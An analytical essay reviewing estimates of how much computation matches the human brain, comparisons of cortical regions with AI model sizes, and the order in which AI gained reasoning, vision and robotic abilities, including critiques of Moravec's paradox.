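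Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, checked his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a person. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Beating people at chess also turned out to need much less computing power than Deep Blue had. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano saying in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough.

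### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Coefficient Giving after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith tries to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software.

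Carlsmith finds problems with both steps of Moravec's calculation. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Carlsmith also looked at two artificial networks that predict the pulses of the retina's output cells. Scaled up to a million output cells, they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks may do much more arithmetic than necessary, and predicting exact pulses is a different task from finding edges.

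Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds a further factor of a thousand to the uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, depending on which retinal cells one counts, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The ratio of volumes ranges from about 4,000 to 100,000 because published sizes for the retina differ. Moravec's figure for the retina gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and the estimates based on artificial networks give between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. In a 1998 comment on Moravec's work, Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons because the retina's tissue is built differently from the brain's. Moravec replied that vision matters so much to survival that the retina probably computes more for its size than average tissue, in which case his figure for the brain would be too high.

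Carlsmith puts more weight on a method that doesn't depend on any one region. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimates that each receives a pulse between once a second and once every ten seconds, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second in total. He allows 1 to 100 operations per event to cover its effect on the receiving neuron and possible complications such as learning. The resulting estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

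He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Physics provides some support for the upper figure. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only around 10²¹ ordinary operations per second. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain need not work by ordinary operations.

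### An estimate from visual cortex

Carlsmith also made an estimate that depends directly on how much of the brain serves vision, which he describes in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). It starts with EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and needs about a billion operations per photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take about 10¹⁰ operations per second.

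The next step is to decide how much of the brain does the same job. Carlsmith puts visual cortex at 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. In his middle case, he supposes that 1% of its capacity goes to something like sorting pictures, which is between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the whole brain. He also supposes that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. The whole brain then needs

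10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

His estimates are 10¹³ in the low case and about 3 × 10¹⁷ in the high case. He calls the two numbers he assumed "very made-up" and treats the result only as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

A larger share for visual cortex makes the estimate smaller, because the same computing then represents more of the brain. Carlsmith notes that the share would probably be larger if he counted synapses or energy instead of neurons. Visual cortex covers about 27% of the human cortex, which contains nearly all of the brain's synapses. If visual cortex also had around a quarter of the synapses, the middle estimate would fall to about 4 × 10¹⁴. Better anatomical data could therefore change the estimate by a factor of 2.5 to 25. We could not use such data to determine what fraction of visual cortex is used to recognise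 a photograph, or how far the network falls short of human vision. Carlsmith's guesses for the network's shortfall alone differ by a factor of 100.

### Copying the brain's methods instead of its cells

Byrnes accepts much of Carlsmith's method but thinks that a machine would need less computing power. He starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, allows one operation for each, and treats 10¹⁴ operations per second as a very conservative upper limit. One gaming graphics card could do about that much in January 2023, and he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of that date would be enough for human-level AI. He set a demanding standard for human-level AI, which was that the machine could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

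Most of the reduction in computing power that Byrnes estimates comes from not simulating neurons. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he gives the example of a ring of about 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A computer could simulate all 30 cells and their connections, or it could use one line of code to calculate the sine of a number that increases with time. He guesses that engineers who understood the brain's learning methods could reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100 in this way, and says he offers no justification for the number.

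Carlsmith uses a graphics chip, the V100, to show how far counting a system's parts could overestimate its computing power. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might budget one operation for every transistor at every tick of its clock, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip can actually perform about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synaptic events might overestimate the brain's useful computing in the same way, although nobody knows by how much. It could also underestimate it if important computing happens inside cells.

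Byrnes expects much smaller savings from leaving out parts of the brain. Some of the brain serves functions that a scientist's mind doesn't need, such as smell, and he thinks omitting all of these would save "a factor of 2 or something, not orders of magnitude". He thinks the whole cerebellum is a way of coping with slow nerve signals, so a fast chip would not need it. But leaving it out hardly changes an estimate based on synapses.

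Jacob Cannell, who argued for a single learning procedure throughout the cortex, objected to Byrnes's conclusion. He agreed that about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second was the better estimate, but denied that a graphics card capable of 10¹⁴ operations per second could handle them. Graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large tables of numbers with few zeros. Connections in the brain are sparse, so a table of them would be mostly zeros. Cannell calculated that a card would need about 10¹⁷ operations per second to process it, a thousand times more than Byrnes had concluded. He added that fetching the connections from memory would take about 100 cards in any case. Byrnes replied that a machine could store the same knowledge far more compactly than the brain does.

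### What leaving out perception and movement would save

According to the discount argument, a reasoning machine does not need the sensory and motor share of the brain's computation. If that share is *s*, the machine needs only 1 − *s* of the brain's total computation, so the requirement falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| What the machine leaves out | Share, *s* | Requirement falls by a factor of |
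|---|---|---|
| The cerebellum, counted by synapses | 0.02 to 0.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Sensory and motor cortex, by area, in humans | 0.47 to 0.49 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Sensory and motor cortex, by area, in macaques | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| The cerebellum, counted by neurons | 0.80 | 5 |
| Nine tenths of the brain | 0.90 | 10 |

The second and third rows are only rough because they treat area as a guide to computation and ignore the rest of the brain. Still, based on the human figures, leaving out perception and movement cuts the estimate of computing power by about half. It would cut the estimate tenfold only if perception and movement accounted for nine tenths of the brain's computation, and none of the human measurements that seem relevant to computing are close to that share.

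Carlsmith's main range covers a factor of 10,000, so halving an estimate by leaving out half the brain is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the total. Moravec reported that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every year in the 1990s. At that rate, a twofold reduction would bring a forecast forward by one year and a tenfold reduction by a little over three, while the two ends of Carlsmith's range are 13 years apart. Carlsmith expected that tasks such as scientific reasoning might not need the whole brain, but he thought the reduction was unlikely to reach a factor of ten.

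A reasoning machine would need about half as much computing power as a complete artificial person, whether the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second or 10¹⁷. This ratio is useful for comparing the two machines, but it does little to settle whether either is affordable.

The saving shrinks if the machine has to replace some of what it leaves out, such as the parts of parietal cortex that people use for both space and mathematics. If it leaves out a share *s* of the brain's computation but must replace a fraction *r* of that share, it needs 1 − *s* + *rs* of the total. If *r* is a tenth, a machine that leaves out half of the computation needs 55% of the total, and the saving falls from a factor of 2 to 1.8. A machine that leaves out nine tenths needs 19%, and the saving falls from a factor of 10 to about 5. Large savings are therefore much more sensitive to the assumption that reasoning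 is possible without the senses.

These figures are all for running a finished system. Training one takes far more computation, because it means running the system over and over. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needed about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify one picture. Byrnes points out that 20 years of growing up takes a person only about 20 times as much computation as one year of adult work, while an extrapolation from language models put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference. A forecaster predicting when developers can afford to create a reasoning machine also has to choose between these ratios, and that choice affects the forecast far more than whether the machine can see.

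### Shakirov's remaining 30 per cent

Other writers have compared regions of the brain with AI systems one at a time, without estimating a total for the whole brain. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, used this approach to argue that AI was most of the way to human level. His paper is a clear example of the remainder argument.

He assigned roughly 15% of the cortex each to basic vision, recognising images and actions, detecting and tracking objects, and recognising and producing speech, and 10% to learning from reward. He judged that artificial networks worked at about human level in all of these, which together made up 70%. Another 10% handled basic movement, which he thought inessential to intelligence because people born without fingers develop normal intelligence. The remaining 20% handled complex reasoning, language and the use of tools.

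Shakirov saw no reason why the rest should be much harder than the part already matched, since the cortex has a similar structure throughout. Image recognition had taken about three years to go from AlexNet's success in 2012 to better-than-human scores. A chat program based on an artificial neural network had recently outperformed the older program Cleverbot, and he expected human-level reasoning within another three years.

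That had not happened by 2019, when the language model GPT-2 could write some basic prose but was nowhere near human-level reasoning. Shakirov's first mistake was about which brain regions AI had matched. For vision he relied largely on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, on which the best networks made fewer mistakes than people. But visual cortex also judges depth, follows movement and guides the hands. A network that beats people at sorting photographs has matched only one function of visual cortex, and Carlsmith's middle case assigns that function 1% of the tissue.

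Shakirov's results for speech did not support the claim either. The best system got about 22% of words wrong in noisy recordings, compared with 12% for people, and it also did worse than people on European accents. It beat them only on clear recordings of people reading news. Shakirov wrote that AI had not yet surpassed people at speech recognition, but he still counted the whole 15% as matched. He assigned the parietal lobe to detecting and tracking objects, although mathematicians also use part of it in their work. Removing speech and the parietal lobe from his list lowers the matched share from 70% to 40%.

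The forecast would still have been unreliable with the correct share, because the remaining cortex could have been harder to match. ImageNet came with a correct label for every photograph, but no comparable collection existed for long chains of reasoning, so the three years image recognition took were a poor guide to how long reasoning would take.

Shakirov had a second argument that did not depend on the brain. He thought that a network good enough at predicting the next word would have to write consistently and show common sense, because inconsistent text is improbable. Developers later improved machine reasoning largely by building better word predictors. Unlike a percentage taken from the map of the cortex, this argument suggested a method, although he was too optimistic about the date.

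### Matching synapses to parameters

By 2022 language models were large enough to compare numerically with the brain. One comparison treated each synapse as a parameter. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, so at a thousand synapses per neuron it would have 16 trillion parameters. Multiplying that total by a region's share of the cortex gives the size of an artificial network that should match the region.

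For language, this version used Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two classic language regions, which make up three of the roughly 50 areas on Brodmann's chart. That is 6% of the areas, and so perhaps 6% of the cortex. Its estimate was 400 to 700 billion parameters, close to the 540 billion of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. In fact, 6% of 16 trillion is 960 billion, which is still within a factor of two of PaLM.

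The same method greatly overestimates the number of parameters needed for hearing. The auditory areas make up 7% of the cortex, which implies a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters. That is over 700 times as many as the roughly 1.5 billion in OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, which transcribed speech nearly as well as people. For vision, at 30% of the cortex, the estimate is 4.8 trillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the image generator Stable Diffusion had.

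These gaps have reasonable explanations. Auditory cortex also locates sounds, recognises voices and follows music, none of which Whisper had to do. Visual cortex has to repeat its detectors across the scene, while artificial networks can reuse the same weights. But if one parameter corresponds to about two synapses for language and over 700 for hearing, a match in language gives no reason to expect one in planning.

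The match in language also depended on a low figure for synapses. Pakkenberg's estimate of 150 trillion synapses in the neocortex is equivalent to over 9,000 per neuron. At that density, the two language areas would need 9 trillion parameters, about 17 times as many as PaLM had, and the gap for hearing would grow to a factor of nearly 7,000. PaLM could also answer science questions and solve arithmetic problems, which people do partly with other regions, so 6% of the cortex was probably the wrong share to compare it with.

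A more recent version, *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs* (2025 or later), compares parameters with neurons instead of synapses. Parakeet, a speech recogniser with 600 million parameters, has 6 for each of the roughly 100 million neurons in the primary auditory area. Kokoro, which turns text into speech, has 0.8 parameters for each neuron in Broca's area, and SAM2, which picks out objects in images, has 1.6 for each neuron in the primary visual area. At the same ratios, a reasoning system matching the 1.3 billion neurons in the prefrontal cortex would need about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The post describes this as strikingly close to the 12 to 14 billion parameters of several capable small models.

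This version has the advantage that it uses the senses to predict something about reasoning. But its ratios are fairly consistent only because it compares whole tasks with small pieces of cortex. A person also needs the later visual areas to pick out an object. Using all of the visual cortex, which has 27% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, gives SAM2 only about 0.05 parameters per neuron. Using all of the auditory cortex lowers Parakeet's ratio to about 0.5. The prediction for the prefrontal cortex would then range from about 70 million to 1 billion parameters, well below the sizes of the models that are supposed to confirm it.

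Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, scored 84.8% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with about 90% for human experts. This is good evidence that a fairly small network can answer difficult exam questions, but it doesn't show that the network can do everything the prefrontal cortex does, such as keeping a plan going for weeks as circumstances change.

The two versions also contradict each other. At a thousand parameters per neuron, the prefrontal cortex would need 1.3 trillion parameters, at least 160 times what the later version predicts. A language model of its time supported each version, but such support was easy to find because developers have released models with anything from under a billion to over a trillion parameters. A fairer test would specify the region, the unit and the level of performance before looking at the size of any model.

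## What the record of AI shows

We can test the difficulty argument against the order in which machines acquired their abilities. Van Essen's estimates for humans give vision about 27% of the cortex and movement about 7%. If a function is harder to build the more cortex it occupies, machines should have learned to handle objects long before they learned to recognise them. Reasoning should have come before both if it occupies only the small remainder that the allocation claim describes.

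The measurements change the prediction for reasoning, placing it after movement and before vision, because the multiple-demand network, which people use for unfamiliar problems, covers perhaps 15% of the human cortex. Under the premise about evolution, vision and movement should have come late because they are very old, while language, which is far more recent, should have come early.

### From chess to research mathematics

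AI did succeed first at reasoning by fixed rules. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1996 another program, EQP, solved an algebra problem that had stumped mathematicians for about 60 years, and the following year Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. A person still had to move Deep Blue's pieces, and a person also had to place the stones for Google DeepMind's AlphaGo when it beat one of the best players of the board game Go in 2016.

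Image recognition improved suddenly in 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct category was among AlexNet's first five guesses for about 85% of the photographs, compared with 74% for the runner-up. Within three years the best networks made fewer mistakes than a practised person. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. They lacked the graphics chips to run the networks.

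Fluent language took longer. ChatGPT could converse on almost any subject when it appeared at the end of 2022, about a year and a half after Mitchell had listed conversation among the hardest tasks for machines.

After that, AI advanced fastest in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. In the same month, Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI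 warned that the others could contain errors.

The research organisation METR measures AI progress in software by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours. Anthropic, which makes both models, says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

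### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots have progressed much less evenly. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February. All three navigation tasks, which included delivering food and inspecting the seabed, had reached at least pilot use. The only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks to do so was picking up and moving varied items in warehouses, which robots do correctly more than 99% of the time, according to roboticists interviewed for the study. Robots could fold laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably in tests, but none had assembled flat-pack furniture or made a pasta dish.

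The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks, such as washing a greasy pan, turning a sock inside out and unlocking a door with a key, that he expected to defeat existing methods. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence adapted its general model to these tasks, usually with less than nine hours of data for each. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the company's gripper, although a robot could peel an orange with a metal tool.

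Holson had thought spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, and handling keys and socks would require hands with many fingers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a comment in which he wrote that he had been wrong, because the robots managed with cameras and pincers. So, at least for these tasks, robots did not need better hands.

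These robots had practised each task before the test. Homes add another problem because each has different furniture and objects. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls coping with new settings the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported on trials in 30 homes that its robot had never entered. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners met to within an inch, or make a bed. It had up to a minute per toy and three minutes per towel. A trial counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish the task or a person had to step in for safety.

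Figure's robot passed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to a column by Леви, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It had learned the same three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The figures are the company's own, and no independent experts have reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Even by these figures, the robot failed nearly half the time, which is far from useful. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, as Market Business News reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also describes completing unfamiliar household tasks reliably as an open research challenge.

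The robot's body may account for some of the failures. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, reports a test of a later Physical Intelligence model on a pair of large industrial arms. The model had learned to fold laundry with smaller arms and had no laundry data from the large ones. It folded a shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience of controlling robots remotely, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts when they first tried the task with the large arms. Presumably they could all fold a shirt with their own hands almost every time, but even with a human motor cortex they did only about as well as the model when they had to work through an unfamiliar machine.

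The same model was less impressive on tasks it had not learned. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer unless a person talked it through the steps. Even this task may not have been very new, because the training data included a robot arm putting a bottle into an air fryer.

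By November 2026, general-purpose language models held the top two places in an index of robot controllers described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in such rankings, but it also says most tasks for real robots remain unsolved.

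In a test by Artificial Analysis, another company that compares AI models, nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across all the tasks. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it.

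### Why recognition came before handling

The table sets the share of the human cortex that each function occupies beside one or two things that machines have achieved.

| Function | Share of human cortex | What machines have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 7% | Three chores in unfamiliar homes, 56% of the time (2026) |
| Hearing | 8% | Transcribing speech nearly as well as people (2022) |
| Reasoning about new problems | Perhaps 15% | Beating the chess champion (1997), gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad (2025) |
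| Vision | 27% | Sorting photographs with fewer mistakes than people (2015) |

Machines learned to recognise images long before they could handle objects skilfully, although visual cortex is about four times as large as motor cortex. If tasks that use more brain tissue were harder for machines, the order would have been the reverse. The comparison is imperfect, because visual cortex does more than classify photographs, and some failures of handling may be failures of vision, as when a robot drops a plate because it misjudged the distance. Even so, machines have matched much more of what visual cortex does than of what the hands do.

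A defender of the argument could add the cerebellum to the tissue for movement, but this helps only if we count neurons, because the cerebellum has very few of the brain's synapses. If half of its 69 billion neurons serve the senses and movement, that is over 34 billion, compared with about 4 billion in visual cortex. Movement would then be the larger function, and we would expect it to arrive late in AI, as it did.

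The argument fits the record somewhat better within movement. The hand takes up much more of the primary motor area than the leg does, and robots could walk before they could handle objects. Rivière and Denain offer a simpler explanation, that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. To pick up the glass, it also has to control the force of its grip.

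The supply of training data explains better than the amount of brain tissue why AI has advanced further in recognizing objects than in handling them. People had put millions of photographs online, and the ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million labeled ones. The web also contained enormous amounts of text and computer code. It has much less that would teach a robot to clean a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions for moving the arm, because everyone already knows how to do it and nobody can put it into words. The company therefore attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data.

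Two experiments support this reading. Physical Intelligence gave the Olympic tasks to a standard model that understands pictures and text but has no general training on robot data. It failed at all of them, even after the same kind of practice on each task. Figure trained two versions of its system that were identical except that one first learned from a large collection of videos of people at work. In unfamiliar homes, that version passed 56% of the trials and the other passed about 9%. Both versions did the same chores, so the amount of brain tissue people use for those chores can't explain the difference.

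Both companies have reasons to emphasise data. Physical Intelligence sells the idea of a general robot model, and Figure has paid people $15 million to record themselves, according to its *Introducing Index*. Figure says it receives 30 minutes of video every second and plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing within a year. The results may still be right, but it would be good to see someone else repeat the comparison.

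Data cannot fully explain the order in which AI gained its abilities. Chess programs needed hardly any data, because they could work out the consequences of each move from the rules. Plenty of text was already online in 2012, but AI didn't produce fluent language until a decade later, after a new network design, the transformer, and much more computing power. The success of language models at controlling robots also suggests that knowledge from other sources can make up for some missing robot data.

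Some of the remaining difficulty may come from how a model is connected to a robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which GPT-6 Astra or a close successor directed real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new control software that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

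### Narayanan's criticism

Narayanan would object to the table above, because whoever chose its entries already knew the results. Nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a broad sample of tasks, and he argues that people who say the evidence supports it consider only the tasks that interest AI researchers.

He sorts tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers solve thousands of these, but they get little attention. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and these also get little attention because there is so little progress on them. The third group contains tasks like football, which are easy for people and hard for machines, and the fourth contains tasks like searching the web, which are hard for people and easy for machines. Anyone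 who looks only at the last two groups will find that tasks that are easier for people are harder for machines, even if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated or rise together across all tasks.

This objection is a good one against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is less effective against what Moravec wrote in 1988. He compared particular abilities, setting intelligence tests and checkers against the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, and that comparison was correct at the time, regardless of what a graph of all tasks would show.

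Narayanan also argues that belief in the paradox gives people false comfort about robotics, because if they assume that handling objects is inherently hard, they won't prepare for sudden progress like that in computer vision around 2012. He wrote this in January 2026, and results from later that year make his warning look sensible. According to Playground, the best systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, and then the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months.

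### Erdil's forecasts

Narayanan says that the paradox cannot predict which problems will be easy for AI. Erdil had used it to make such predictions in December 2024, guided by his evolutionary account. He expected AI to automate four kinds of work earlier than most: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected work that depends on perception and dexterity, such as that of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, to take longer to automate. He gave no dates, so we can check only the order in which AI automates these kinds of work.

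His forecast for mathematics has done very well. His forecast for software has done well for the amount of code AI writes, but less well for the amount of software released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The pattern in music is similar. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that AI had generated about a third of the tracks it received each day, but these accounted for only about 0.5% of listening.

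The forecast for management is harder to judge. Erdil thought that people would keep these jobs for social and legal reasons while AI made them more productive, so finding human managers at a company doesn't show whether he was right. His forecast for manual work has held up so far, because robots still fail at nearly half of simple chores and are not close to replacing plumbers.

Driving is an exception to his general rule about perception and movement. It requires constant attention to the road and quick reactions, but self-driving taxis were already carrying paying passengers when he wrote, and Rivière and Denain describe their deployment as widespread. He could reply that driving takes little dexterity, since a car needs only steering, acceleration and braking. But the rule would then be about handling objects, and how long ago vision evolved would no longer help to explain which jobs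 are hard to automate.

These successes are also weaker evidence for the evolutionary account than they seem. A week before Erdil's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems of the time, so a reader might have forecast rapid progress in mathematics from the news alone. Erdil also expected early automation wherever AI could learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Software is both recent in evolutionary terms and rich in data, so success there cannot show which of the two mattered.

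Cases where evolutionary age and available data predict different results are more useful. Image recognition is one, because vision is much older than language but machines mastered sorting photographs first. This counts against a simple ranking by age. Household robots are another. The evolutionary account correctly predicts their slow start, but not how much their results depended on videos of human work. Erdil can accommodate this, since he thinks data can compensate for algorithms worse than the brain's, but he then needs an estimate of the available data to predict when machines will master a task.

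### Reasoning in closed and open settings

Narayanan also argues that reasoning in general was never easy for AI. Early programs could reason only in closed settings such as chess, where the rules are complete. They failed at open-ended reasoning because it needs common sense, which was supposed to be hard for AI. He considers reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research "still very much unsolved". He suggests that the limit may be a lack of ways to check answers. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but no program can test millions of legal arguments that way.

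The results in mathematics are consistent with this. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and a formal proof is either valid or not, so his explanation predicts fast progress in mathematics. But the results are also evidence that AI reasoning is no longer confined to the extremely narrow domains in which he says the older symbolic programs worked. Research mathematics is far broader than chess, and choosing which approach to try takes more than following rules, even if checking the result doesn't.

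Scientific research is a more direct test, and the evidence so far supports him. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents failed at judging what would count as a sound answer, for which no automatic check was available. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and research agents are improving quickly.

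Household tasks can test the same kind of judgement without requiring much dexterity. *HomeLoop* (2026) describes a simulation in which a robot works alongside connected household devices. Gemma, an open model from Google, passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed 9 of them in at least one other home. A fixed script could complete every task in the trials, so none was physically impossible. The researchers tried one of the tasks in eight homes, and in seven of them Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.
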